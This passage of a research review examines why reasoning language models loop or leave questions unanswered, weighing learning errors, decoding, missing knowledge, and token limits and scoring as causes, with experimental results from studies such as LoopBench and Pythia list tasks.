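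The results for smaller networks fit the proposition less well. On the shorter spokes, a one-layer network gave the jump back an average probability of 0.745 at the hub, compared with 0.286 for the usual twelve-layer network. Long loops inflate the first figure because they contribute more visits, but it is still 0.532 when every walk counts equally. Pipis and colleagues suggest that small networks overestimate the jump's probability because the jump is common and simple to learn, and leave this for future work. A one-layer network is unlikely to recognise its own ignorance, but the result does show that the proposition is not the whole explanation.

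These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. In the original experiments, a programming error caused the networks to train on padding, the filler tokens that make sequences equal in length. Pipis and colleagues retrained the affected networks. Some details changed, including how far the networks overestimate the jump back, but the main conclusions did not. The error did not affect the tests on existing reasoning models.

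### Returning to the same mistake

A network can also loop even when it has everything it needs. In a further version of the task, the training walks chose a spoke at random, followed it to the tip, and went back to the start if it was the wrong one. The ideal behaviour is to give each spoke a probability of 0.2 and keep trying. The trained network came close to this, but its small errors persisted, so a spoke that was slightly more likely than the others on one visit to the hub tended to be the most likely on the next.

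Greedy decoding turned these small preferences into loops. The network visited its most frequent spoke about twelve times per walk and reached the goal on 44.43% of puzzles. With sampling, visits to that spoke fell to about two per walk and accuracy rose to around 99%. The network's second-ranked spoke, which greedy decoding never took, also stayed the same across 60% of consecutive visits, so the network was not just copying its earlier choices. When the researchers made the training walks slightly less likely to repeat a spoke, greedy looping disappeared and accuracy reached 100%.

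A failed attempt can even make a wrong choice more likely. Pipis and colleagues built a version with ten spokes, in which the training walks took the correct spoke with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong spokes with probability 0.125. A learner that can't tell the spokes apart can still identify the wrong one it has just tried, because that spoke now appears in its walk. Its best prediction gives that spoke a probability of 0.125 and each of the other nine about 0.097. Greedy decoding therefore returns to the spoke that has just failed. The trained network was right on 15% of puzzles under greedy decoding and on about 80% at temperature 1.

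A trace from OpenThinker3-1.5B shows a similar pattern. The problem concerns eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model makes an error which implies that the last digit is 0, writes "This is a contradiction", then restarts the analysis and repeats the error several times. QwQ-32B corrected the mistake when it continued from the same point. Later, OpenThinker3-1.5B finds all three sets of digits that it needs for one case, but repeats them until it runs out of tokens instead of counting them and moving on. It writes that there is a contradiction, but neither declines to answer nor changes its method.

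Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, measured this kind of return directly by counting the failed runs on the 2025 AIME that repeatedly resumed from a line of reasoning already found to be invalid. Under greedy decoding, the share was 83% for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 52% for the 7B version and 44% for the 14B version. With nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens up to a set total probability, the shares fell to 48%, 38% and 28%. The two sets of figures aren't perfectly comparable, because a problem that a model solves under one setting is not counted among that setting's failures. Even under greedy decoding, more than half of the 14B model's failed runs contained no such loop.

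Wolf and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why repeated rechecking may achieve nothing. In their model of reasoning, ruling out a step also rules out everything that would follow from it, so finding an early error helps far more than finding a late one. If rechecking can flag only steps in the second half of a solution until it has ruled them all out, the chance of a correct first step doesn't improve for an exponentially large number of attempts, roughly a thousand for a twenty-step solution. A model could therefore use up its token limit rechecking the details of an approach that was wrong from the first step.

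The same early error can also end in a wrong answer. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes models that adopt a wrong approach early and then keep building on it consistently. Whether such a run loops or ends in an answer seems to depend on what the model does next rather than on whether it has noticed the error.

A model may repeat a failed action even after being told explicitly that it failed. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined a small language model acting as an agent, which carries out tasks by issuing commands to software. Of its failed actions, 31% were exact repeats of a command that had already failed in the same run. Blocking these repeats during decoding cut the figure to 8%. Deleting the failed command from the record made the problem worse, because greedy decoding produces the same command again whenever it starts from the same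 text.

### How a loop strengthens itself

At the start of a loop, the model's next-token probabilities look fairly normal. In the two OpenThinker traces that Pipis and colleagues examined, the probability of the most likely token then climbed towards 1 as the repetition continued. They reproduced the effect in the star graph by making one training walk in a thousand a pure loop. These examples barely changed how the network began a walk, but once it had gone back a few times, its own text resembled them, and the probability of going back again rose towards 1. At temperature 0.2, the average number of returns per walk increased from about 6 to 34, and accuracy halved.

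This growth in confidence helps explain why sampling can fail to break a loop that has already started. If each token has a 99% chance of continuing the loop, the chance that the loop lasts another 500 tokens is below 1%. At 99.9% per token, it is about 61%.

Duan and colleagues traced the process inside two models. Attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction, was concentrated on the very beginning of the text and on the most recent tokens. Once the recent text consists of repetitions, the model bases its next prediction mostly on them, which makes another repetition more likely. That repetition then becomes part of the recent text. The model's activations at corresponding words also became almost identical from one repetition to the next.

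A long loop is therefore poor evidence of deep uncertainty. A model that repeats "I'm not sure" two thousand times may be giving each token a probability near 1, and the length of the run mostly shows how stable the loop is. The loop could still have started because the model recognised that it didn't know the answer, so what happened just before the loop is better evidence of whether it did.

### Loops of digits and loops of sentences

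Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a set of 700 questions, to provoke two kinds of loop. In a number loop, the model keeps producing the same digits, and in a statement loop, it repeats whole sentences. Duan and colleagues count a number loop when the repeated stretch exceeds 500 tokens, because no task asks for more than 500 digits.

Number loops tend to arise when a correct calculation produces a repeating pattern, such as the string of zeros in some square roots. The zeros fill the recent text and make another zero even more probable, so these loops don't look like a reaction to missing knowledge. They occurred in 14 to 25% of responses from models with no reasoning training. They also persisted at temperature 1, as one would expect if the pattern had already pushed the probabilities close to certainty.

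Statement loops are more relevant to the strong claim. They occurred in 4 to 45% of responses from the open reasoning models, but in under 3% of responses from base models and models trained only to follow instructions. Duan and colleagues grouped sentences by the model's internal representations of them, and detected that the model circled through the same ideas before it began repeating the same wording. Just before a loop, words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually frequent, and the model's attention to them was unusually high.

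Duan and colleagues conclude that statement loops begin at an impasse. Their observation that attempts at self-correction often precede these loops comes close to the strong claim. In one example, the model writes, "I think I cannot solve it. But maybe I can try". If the first sentence is accurate, the model has reported its own limitation before looping. But the second sentence returns to the problem, so the model continues despite the report. The learning-error view explains this more simply. In reasoning traces, "but" and "wait" commonly introduce a return to earlier material, so a model that often writes them has many chances to take an easy step back.

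This conclusion rests on a correlation found by comparing 50 looping and 50 non-looping samples. The researchers did not remove the impasse, or the doubtful words, to see whether the loop would stop. Their instructions may also have encouraged looping, because they told every model to be meticulous and leave out no steps, which left little room to shorten a long division or abandon it.

Duan and colleagues also built a detector to predict statement loops from the model's activations. Across eight models, it caught 64 to 76% of them before the repetition began, on average 1,300 to 1,900 tokens ahead, but it also raised false alarms on 24 to 34% of normal runs. These rates look respectable when looping and normal runs are equally common, but if only 5% of runs looped, most alarms would be false even at the best of these rates. The early warnings support the finding that a loop takes shape before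 the text repeats, but they don't show that the activations represent a lack of knowledge.

On model size, the two main studies seem to disagree. Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less, while Duan and colleagues saw no significant relationship with size and blamed the way models generate text rather than limited capacity. Separating the two kinds of loop removes much of the conflict. These are the LoopBench rates that Duan and colleagues report at a temperature of 0.6:

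| Model | Number loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% | 56.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |

Statement loops become rarer as models get larger in both families, but in Qwen3 number loops become more common and cancel out the improvement. The loops that resemble wavering therefore follow the pattern that Pipis and colleagues describe, at least in these two families. The large difference between the families also shows that size is far from the only influence.

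### Changing only the decoding

If decoding causes loops, the same model should get stuck on a problem under one decoding setting and finish it under another. *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (2026), a study of a technique for speeding up text generation, tested both greedy decoding and sampling on 500 problems. Greedy runs reached 16,000 tokens on 46 problems and sampled runs on 16, with eight problems in common. Sampling therefore finished 38 of the 46 problems where greedy decoding ran on, without adding to the model's knowledge.

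Most of the long greedy runs contained almost no exact repetition. The model kept rechecking its work sentence by sentence, which is closer to what people mean by wavering than repeating one phrase would be. However, the study flagged these runs by length alone, so a few may have been making progress, and a finished run isn't necessarily correct. Some of the turnover may also be chance, because even greedy decoding can vary from run to run. When Pipis and colleagues had QwQ-32B continue the same trace five times, they got two different continuations. Still, chance is unlikely to account for a fall from 46 to 16.

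Researchers can also penalise repetition directly. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) reports that a penalty on tokens that would extend a repeated sequence eliminated all detected loops in two models, once certain characters were no longer exempt. But the penalty also damaged output that needs repetition, such as JSON, a structured data format. The share of valid JSON fell from 31.1% to 17.8% in one model and from 26.7% to 11.1% in the other. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports a similar drawback with a general repetition penalty and describes an alternative that reduces loops by editing a small number of internal weights.

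These remedies show that decoding and a few internal components can keep a loop going. They are weaker evidence of how the loop began, because blocking repeated text would also stop a loop that started because the model recognised that it did not know the answer. The sampling comparison is better evidence, since it uses no penalty on repetition and the model still finishes many of the problems.

### Slow reasoning near an almost correct solution

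A model that has nearly solved a problem may also take a long time to settle. In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied models that write no reasoning trace and instead reason by repeatedly updating a hidden state, a list of numbers that encodes the current attempt. They tested four designs on Sudoku, mazes, the arithmetic game Countdown and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

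A correct solution acts as a fixed point, a state that further updates leave unchanged. On hard puzzles, two almost identical starting states could take very different amounts of time to reach it. The slow runs passed close to saddle points, which draw the computation in from some directions and let it escape in others. When the researchers decoded these states, they found nearly correct solutions, such as a Sudoku grid with a repeated digit or a maze route with a dead end. Runs that passed through more of these regions also switched between candidate answers more often.

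Lai and colleagues then watched the wavering emerge as they trained a small model to solve systems of eight equations in eight unknowns, using arithmetic in which every value is 0, 1 or 2. Early in training, the model moved smoothly to the nearest stable state, which was usually a wrong answer. When it began to solve the problems, those wrong answers were no longer stable, but they still slowed it down as it passed them. The model thus began to waver at the same time as it became able to leave a wrong answer.

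This result reverses the strong claim, but it doesn't carry over directly to DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5.5. A language model adds each token to a text that it can't revise, whereas the models in the study overwrite their state at every update. The slow runs in the study also eventually reached a solution, so they explain delay rather than endless repetition. The paper presents its result as a general feature of reasoning on hard problems, but all the models tested reason in a hidden state.

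### What the learning-error view leaves open

Pipis and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic task leaves out much of what real reasoning models do. In the star graph, they know every possible step and its correct probability. In a mathematical argument, the same step can be written in countless ways, and several causes of looping may act at once. Their detailed evidence that the mechanisms operate in existing models comes from two problems and one student model.

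The range of models tested is also limited, and most are open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. LoopBench includes commercial systems from 2025, among them Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, which looped on about 5% of its questions in their thinking modes. Nearly all of those were number loops. Statement loops, the kind that resembles wavering, made up only 0.29% of responses. Either the strongest systems had largely lost the tendency to produce statement loops, or LoopBench no longer triggered it.

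A deeper problem is that Proposition 3.1 starts with a learner that can't tell which step comes next, so a loop of this kind is evidence that the model lacks something, as in the strong claim. One could even argue that the even spread of probability over five spokes itself represents not knowing and causes the failure to choose.

Bachmann and Nagarajan's original experiment is a good answer to that argument. They trained networks on paths that went straight to the goal and never jumped back. These networks had the same difficulty at the hub and spread their probability over the spokes in the same way, but they chose a spoke and were right about as often as chance. The same ignorance led to a wrong answer in these networks and to no answer in the network that had learned from walks that go back, because of that difference in training. Pipis and colleagues suggest that, similarly, many models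 trained only to follow instructions loop less than reasoning models because their training text contains fewer backward steps.

This argument is about steps that a model can't work out. If the model is instead missing a fact, such as the year the Ardmoor bridge opened, uncertainty itself might make it fall back on repetition.

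## The view that uncertainty causes loops without being recognised

Suppose a model loops on the question about the Ardmoor bridge because it never learned the date. No year is much more probable than any other, so no continuation specific to the question is as likely as repeating what the model has already written. The missing knowledge causes the loop without anything in the model having to represent it as missing. This explanation is simpler than the strong claim, which adds that the model registers the gap and holds back.

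This view resembles Proposition 3.1, in which probability spreads over steps that the learner can't tell apart. However, the view doesn't depend on training text full of backward steps, so it also covers missing facts and models not trained to reason.

### Varying with a gap and standing for one

When a car runs low on petrol, the engine sputters and the needle of the fuel gauge drops. A mechanic could learn to infer an empty tank from the sputter, but only the gauge represents the amount of fuel. It is there so that the driver can act on it, and it can be wrong. If the needle sticks at "empty" when the tank is full, the driver will stop for petrol she doesn't need. A sputter can't be wrong in that way, because even when a dirty spark plug causes it, it doesn't represent the fuel level as low.

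A state inside a model represents a gap in its knowledge if it guides the model to act as though the gap exists, even when the model does know the answer. A state that only flattens the probabilities until repetition becomes the most likely output does not represent a gap. A probe could detect either kind of state.

In *Word Salad Chopper*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) call reasoning models "self-aware" when trapped in loops, because a linear classifier can detect the loops from the models' activations. But what the classifier detects may be only an effect of looping, not the model's recognition of it. To train the classifier, they split traces from 1,000 questions into passages, found where runs of near-duplicates began, and labelled everything from that point on as looping. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the classifier labelled 78 to 94% of passages correctly, depending on the benchmark and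 the temperature.

A model computes its activations from the text so far, so repetitive text will produce distinctive activations whether or not the model is aware of anything. The labels also record whether the text repeats, not whether the model knows the answer. The model made little use of the information in its activations. Under greedy decoding, between 82% and 98% of the passages after the start of a loop were repetitions, and separate software had to cut the loop and prompt the model to finish.

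### Lists longer than the true answer

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) gave the standard statement of the idea that models fall back on repetition when their knowledge runs out. They published it in July 2024, before reasoning models were widely available, and tested Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3. The Pythia models are especially useful here because their eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, were all trained on the same data.

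Epistemic uncertainty is hard to measure, so the researchers wrote prompts to create it. In 95 questions, they asked for 25 members of well-known lists that have no more than 15. One prompt begins a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five. They took another 100 list questions from QAMPARI, a set based on Wikipedia, and made a second version with invented subjects. A model might have to list 25 manga by Haru Tanemura, an artist who doesn't exist. They also asked for biographies of real people at five levels of fame, since a model would know little about the most obscure.

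Each item counts as correct or invented the first time it appears, and as a repetition after that. For the biographies, another language model splits the text into individual facts and checks them against Wikipedia. In one published example, a model has to list 25 planets of the solar system. It names the eight planets correctly, then adds Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno, which count as invented although they all exist. It fills the remaining twelve places by repeating Vesta, Ceres, Pallas and Juno in varying order. It then starts the list again and keeps repeating it.

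### From repetition to invention

Larger Pythia models gave more correct answers and more invented ones, and repeated themselves less. The pattern held when the researchers stopped asking for a fixed number of items, which left the models free to end the list. Repetitions fell from 16.4 per list in the smaller models to 9.7 in the larger ones, while invented answers rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

Longer training had a similar effect. After two to four billion tokens of training, the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters mostly repeated facts, while later versions repeated less and invented more. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, also made most models repeat less and invent more. An exception was Llama 3 70B, whose tuned version gave fewer items of every kind because it often stopped early or changed the subject. Inventions still made up about the same share of the items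 it gave.

The invented subjects give the cleanest comparison because all the models equally lack the knowledge. In the Pythia family, fabrications rose from about 15% of answers in models with under a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. The share of repetitions fell, and none of the models abstained.

Ivgi and colleagues place a third behaviour, degenerate text, between repetition and invention. Such text follows a pattern without repeating itself word for word, as when a biography restates the same film roles in new phrases. There is less evidence for this placement, because the comparisons of model size count only correct, invented and repeated items. The evidence comes mainly from how outputs deteriorate as they get longer. The researchers divided the number of distinct tokens in a text by its length. Wikipedia biographies typically scored between 0.7 and 0.8, while the weaker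 models' outputs fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens.

Within a single output, the order is the opposite, and a model usually gives correct items first, then inventions, and finally repetitions, as it did with the planets. To test this, Ivgi and colleagues scored correct items 3, inventions 2 and repetitions 1, and measured how often an item scored no higher than the one before it. (The inequality in their published formula is reversed, apparently by mistake.) In all 14 models, the lists followed this order far more closely than shuffled lists did, with p-values below 10⁻⁸.

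Some of this order comes from the counting rule, since an item can't be a repetition until it has appeared once. Shuffled lists are therefore a fair baseline only if the repetitions are relabelled after shuffling. The rule doesn't explain why correct items come before inventions, but a model that puts its most probable answers first would produce that order even if it didn't recognise when its knowledge ran out.

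### Sampling and permission to stop

Raising the temperature made Pythia-12B repeat itself less but make up more answers. It also gave fewer correct answers, possibly because sampling sometimes skipped facts that the model held with little confidence. The same trade-off appeared in other models and with nucleus sampling.

By contrast, Pipis and colleagues found that higher temperatures made many reasoning models more accurate on competition mathematics. On those problems, sampling can get a model out of a loop and back to a method it knows, but sampling can't help a model find a manga by Haru Tanemura, because none exists.

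The models might have carried on only because nothing in the prompt suggested that they could stop. To test this, Ivgi and colleagues showed the untuned models three short lists, such as the two moons of Mars, each of which ended when the answers ran out and was followed by a new topic. Pythia and OLMo stopped only slightly more often, and still made up more than seven answers per list on average. Llama 2 and especially Llama 3 changed topic much more often, though the share of made-up answers still rose with model size.

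The behaviour of the Llama models could be a sign of gap detection, since they stopped where weaker models carried on. But the example lists had two, six and five items, so the models could also have learned to keep their lists short. Pythia-410M did something like this. It changed topic remarkably often, but in nearly every case it had written five items, often with repeats, and then kept repeating that list.

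Ivgi and colleagues told the tuned models to list only facts they were sure of and to stop when they could recall no more, but nearly all of the models invented more than before. The researchers infer that the models were presumably "sure" of their inventions, and conclude that fallback behaviour emerges unintentionally. That conclusion goes a little further than the experiments. The researchers never looked inside the models for a representation of missing knowledge, so the models may have had one without acting on it.

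### Other causes of the same repetition

The experiments also leave some doubt about whether missing knowledge causes the repetition. A model that has listed all eight planets has no gap in its knowledge. It needs to reject the request for 17 more because the question has no complete answer. The biographies of obscure people are better evidence, because there are further facts to know, and the larger Pythia models again invented more than the smaller ones.

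Format may also contribute to looping. Numbered lists are highly repetitive even when every item is new. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* compared ordinary prose with structured output such as JSON under default settings. Qwen3-4B looped in none of its prose responses and 21% of its structured ones, while Llama-3.1-8B looped in 7% and 16%. A fair test of whether missing knowledge causes loops would therefore compare loop rates between lists the model can complete and lists it can't, using the same format and length.

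Repetition can begin without any missing fact. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave Pythia-1.4B the first fifty characters of 16,000 ordinary sentences and let it continue under greedy decoding. It repeated itself 82% of the time. They then showed the model each repeated passage twice, with nothing before it, which made the model copy the passage again. The text was identical in both conditions, but the model produced it differently. After ordinary sentences, the model gave the repeated tokens high probability from the start, and many attention heads (components that carry information forward from earlier tokens) contributed. When the model was copying, the probability started low and rose sharply around the second repetition, and fewer heads contributed.

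A repeated passage therefore doesn't show what caused it. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that small models fall back on copying because copying needs only the recent text, which would fit the ordering by size. But the high initial confidence after ordinary sentences seems to conflict with the idea that uncertainty causes repetition.

The timing of the measurements removes some of this conflict. Mahaut and Franzon's prompts ended where the repetition began, so they don't show how uncertain the model was just before that point. Ivgi and colleagues add that a fallback, once selected, may raise the probability of certain tokens and so hide the uncertainty that led to it. That is plausible, but it makes the view hard to refute. If low and high confidence both fit the view, measuring the probabilities can't test it. Researchers would have to vary what a model knows, for example by teaching it the missing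 fact, and see whether the loop disappears.

### Whether looping marks a weaker model

If looping came from recognising a gap in knowledge, the models best at recognising such gaps should loop most. In these experiments, mainly small or briefly trained models loop, and they are unlikely to be good at judging what they know. Stronger models asked about the same invented artist make up works for him instead. On this evidence, looping is a sign of a weaker model rather than of greater self-awareness.

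Defenders of the strong claim can reply that reasoning training changed the ordering. A model that has learned to check its work may propose 1881 for the bridge, question it, then propose 1879 and question that as well. Without the checking, it would have answered 1881. Duan and colleagues provide some support for this reply. They found repeated sentences far more often in reasoning models than in base or instruction-tuned ones. Extending the 2024 ordering would have predicted the opposite, because reasoning models have had more training. Pipis and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues both found that larger models still loop less within many families of reasoning models.

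Recent evidence on factual questions also suggests that the ordering has changed. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* reports that, with limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, two smaller models kept the benefit of a weight edit that had suppressed verbatim repetition. On difficult factual prompts, edited models with 26 and 31 billion parameters often corrected themselves repeatedly until they ran out of tokens or returned to exact repetition. The 31-billion-parameter model spent thousands of tokens on the title of one television episode.

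The model writes "I am looping" and then says it will list the titles correctly, which presupposes that it knows them. If the wording reflects the model's internal state at all, that state concerns the repetition rather than the missing fact. The edit may have contributed to this behaviour, so it isn't a clean test of the original models. Still, the paper's remark that "suppressing repetition cannot supply a missing fact" is what the fallback view predicts.

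Missing knowledge doesn't usually cause loops in reasoning models, however. Duan and colleagues also tested their models on a sample of SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines. A model is bound to lack the knowledge to answer many of these. The open reasoning models looped on between 0 and 7.5% of them, compared with 15 to 62% of the questions in LoopBench, which leaves out anything a model could answer by simple recall. Long procedures apparently provoke loops much more often than obscure subjects do. The loop rates aren't broken down by whether the model knew the answer, so loops could be more common on the questions it couldn't answer.

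Reasoning models still hallucinate as well as loop. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, finds growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, although researchers still dispute this for models that have been through a complete training process. It also lists loops of incorrect reasoning among the typical features of hallucination. A model can therefore invent a step and then repeat it in the same run.

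*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) challenges the fallback view most directly. The researchers gave five reasoning models 1,000 mathematics problems with a flaw, such as a missing condition, and told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. Some runs ended in that reply and others in an invented answer. In the rest, the model reached no conclusion within the token limit, which the researchers call cognitive fixation. Models with greater capacity tended to abstain more often, and to invent answers or fixate less often. In 2024, stronger models had mostly replaced one fallback with another, whereas these models, with explicit permission to abstain, increasingly abstained.

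Liu and colleagues then interrupted the fixated runs wherever the model had written "wait", and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of these cases, the model could correctly abstain at such a point. When asked why the problem had no answer, it often gave the right explanation. A model that can do this is drawing on more than flattened probabilities, so the claim that the uncertainty goes unrecognised looks wrong, at least in these cases.

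The result has limits. A long run contains many places to interrupt, so the model gets many chances to abstain. The request for an explanation also reveals that the problem is unanswerable. Interrupting runs on answerable problems in the same way would show how often the models abstain when they shouldn't. More importantly, a missing condition is a fault in the question, so a model can notice it without knowing the limits of its own knowledge.

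Even if the models recognised the flaw, the result does little to support the strong claim, because they had an approved way to decline and kept going until someone interrupted them. Liu and colleagues found that the models had less confidence in "I don't know" during fixated runs than during runs that ended in abstention, and suggest that this signal was too weak to stop the reasoning. But confidence was also lower in runs that ended in an invented answer, so a weak signal doesn't explain why some runs continue and others invent an answer. Some fixated runs may not have been stuck, because the category includes every run that had reached no conclusion after 10,000 tokens.

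## The view that many missing answers are made by token limits and scoring

A run that has reached no conclusion after 10,000 tokens may be stuck, or it may need another 2,000. A scoring program can't distinguish these cases. On this view, many models that seem unable to commit to an answer were still working when the system stopped them, so their answers are missing because of a token limit that the researchers chose.

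### The arithmetic of a cut-off run

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, start from a run's natural length L, the number of tokens it would take if nothing stopped it. If F(b) is the share of runs that need no more than b tokens, the truncation rate at a limit of b is the share that need more:

ρ(b) = Pr(L > b) = 1 − F(b)

Accuracy is then a weighted sum over the runs that finish and the runs that don't:

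accuracy(b) = F(b) × A_finished + (1 − F(b)) × A_truncated

This holds for any model and any limit, since every run either finishes or doesn't. It is useful because it separates how well a model reasons from how often it finishes.

Nie and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B all 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark, with a limit of 512 tokens. Only 37.4% of the runs finished, and 99.0% of those were right. Of the 62.6% that hit the limit, 31.8% were right. Overall accuracy was 56.9%.

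A run could be marked correct even if it stopped before giving its answer, because the scoring program searched the unfinished text for a boxed value, then for a phrase announcing an answer, and finally took the last number it could find. A stricter program that gave every truncated run zero would have reported an accuracy of 37.0% on the same text, almost 20 points lower.

Missing knowledge explains few of these failures. Qwen3 models can also answer without writing a trace, and in that mode Qwen3-8B got 93.1% right under the same limit, using 152 tokens on average. The model therefore answered at least 36% of the questions correctly without a trace but missed them when it reasoned at length. At 2,048 tokens, the two modes were about equally accurate.

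The newer Qwen3.5-27B did far worse with reasoning switched on. Only 0.7% of its runs finished within 512 tokens, and its accuracy was 18.4%, against 95.5% with reasoning off. Nie and colleagues attribute the drop to size, because their larger models write longer reasoning traces. But the smaller Qwen3.5-9B did slightly worse, at 15.5%, and the 8B model belongs to an earlier generation, so generation may matter more than size. Either way, a short token limit can cut off nearly all of a model's answers to questions it is able to answer.

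### Why hard questions lose their answers first

A hypothetical model can solve any problem if it has enough tokens. Its traces are 2,000 to 6,000 tokens long on easy problems and 6,000 to 14,000 on hard ones, spread evenly across each range. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, it answers every easy problem but leaves three quarters of the hard ones unanswered. With a limit of 10,000, it leaves half of the hard ones unanswered, and with 14,000, none. Someone who saw only the results at 8,000 tokens would find that every finished run was right and every missing answer was on a hard problem. They might conclude that the model declines to answer problems it can't solve, although it could solve all of them with more tokens.

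Real results show the same selection. When Nie and colleagues lowered the limit to 256 tokens, 1.4% of Qwen3-8B's runs finished, and all of them were right. Only very easy problems have traces that short. The limit at which reasoning starts to help also depends on the task, and was about 512 tokens for evaluating Boolean expressions and more than 2,048 for judging what caused an event.

Hard problems would go unanswered if the model recognised that it did not know the answer, but also if it ran out of tokens. The link between difficulty and missing answers is therefore consistent with such recognition, but can't support the claim that it occurred while a large share of runs hit the token limit.

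### Raising the limit in steps

If the limit causes the missing answers, raising it should reduce their number. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Nie and colleagues report accuracy with reasoning of 18.0% at a limit of 1,024 tokens, 54.8% at 2,048 and 71.0% at 4,096. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, gave four reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B, a limit of 32,768 tokens on the same benchmark. Their accuracy on a single attempt was between 94.8% and 96.4%. The comparison is rough, because Althoubi sampled at a temperature of 0.6 while Nie and colleagues used greedy decoding. Althoubi also reports the share of runs that gave an answer alongside each accuracy, and if the accuracies leave out unanswered runs, the rise from 71.0% to about 95% is overstated. Still, most of the apparent inability at 2,048 tokens was gone at 32,768.

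The more striking result comes from *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, which raised the token limit in steps and tracked Pass@64, the share of questions that a model solves at least once in 64 attempts. Pass@64 changed by more than fifty points. On more than half of the questions, all 64 attempts failed at one limit and at least one succeeded at another. Sixty-four failures in a row would normally be convincing evidence that a model can't solve a problem. The benchmarks with 64 attempts have only 30 to 32 problems each, and one success in 64 is a generous standard. Still, if a model can solve a problem when it gets more tokens, its earlier failures were not due to a gap in knowledge.

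The same study found that token limits can distort the grading. Another language model judged the reasoning in each correct solution three times, and a judge that ran out of tokens gave no verdict. Since a solution needed more approvals than rejections, it could fail without any judge rejecting it. The researchers put an upper bound on this effect by recalculating the scores with every unfinished judgement counted as an approval.

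Researchers can avoid some of this confusion by recording why an answer is missing. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models whether contracts supported particular statements. Two small Qwen models had 32,768 tokens for both reasoning and labels, and a response that used them up before giving the labels counted as a failure. But the study lists invalid responses separately from wrong labels, and its follow-up reports retries after service failures separately from first attempts. Readers can therefore tell whether connection errors lowered a score, and can see that Qwen-3.5-4B gave at least one invalid response on three of 30 statements, each of which it judged twelve times.

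Without such records, scoring can even make a model appear to waver. Althoubi's grader distinguishes responses it can't parse from those that give an answer outside the benchmark's options. On a benchmark with four options, one model appeared to use twenty different answers until Althoubi excluded replies that matched none of the options, which left exactly four.

### Making a cut-off trace answer

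Raising the limit takes a lot of compute, and a test that needs less is to stop the reasoning and require an answer. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) did this in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* with seven recent reasoning models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, on five multiple-choice benchmarks in science, medicine and general knowledge. They saved each model's full trace, cut it at a series of lengths, and asked the model to answer from what remained. If a run had already finished, they kept its original answer.

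| Reasoning tokens allowed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 53.4% |
| 500 | 65.5% |
| 1,500 | 71.7% |
| 4,000 | 75.0% |
| 16,000 | 76.8% |
| 64,000 | 77.1% |

The models averaged 76.9% accuracy when left to finish on their own. The most relevant result is that 56.4% of forced answers were right in 6,500 runs that were still going at 1,500 tokens. Under an ordinary limit, all of those runs would have counted as missing answers.

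The share of traces that had reached the answer could be lower than 56.4%, because the models could also eliminate options or guess. They got 53.4% of all questions right without any reasoning. The gain from finishing varied greatly between benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy rose from 72.9% at the 1,500-token cut to 88.3% for full runs. On MedXpertQA, a hard medical benchmark, it rose only from 47.5% to 48.9%. A plausible reason is that many of the science questions need working out, while the medical ones depend more on facts that further reasoning can't supply.

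A guess is less likely to be right on an open-ended problem. Nie and colleagues had the model first try each MATH-500 problem without a reasoning trace, then reason about those it had not settled. They passed any cut-off trace to a separate answering step with its own small token limit. On the problems that needed reasoning, this raised accuracy by 25.4 points over a version where the trace and answer shared one limit. The unfinished traces must have contained much usable work.

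However, demanding an answer doesn't always stop the reasoning. Many models write a marker when they finish thinking, and researchers often insert this marker themselves to cut a trace short. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, tested two methods of choosing where to insert it, on four models and five benchmarks. Sometimes the model carried on reasoning in the space meant for its answer, then wrote a second marker. Depending on the model and the method, this happened in an average of 1.3% to 33.9% of runs. They compared forced and natural endings for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on MATH-500, and there it never happened when the model had written the first marker itself.

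The model carried on reasoning more often when the cut removed more of the trace, and did so in about 40% of runs that lost over nine tenths of their reasoning. Continuations also tended to be longer when more tokens were removed (a correlation of 0.67), which suggests that the model was doing the work it would have done anyway. Koh and colleagues could mostly prevent this by increasing the model's attention to the inserted marker. Accuracy then fell from 91.9% to 79.8% on the 99 MATH-500 problems where R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had carried on under one of the methods, although it rose slightly on the other problems. The extra reasoning was often useful, so these runs weren't abandoned attempts.

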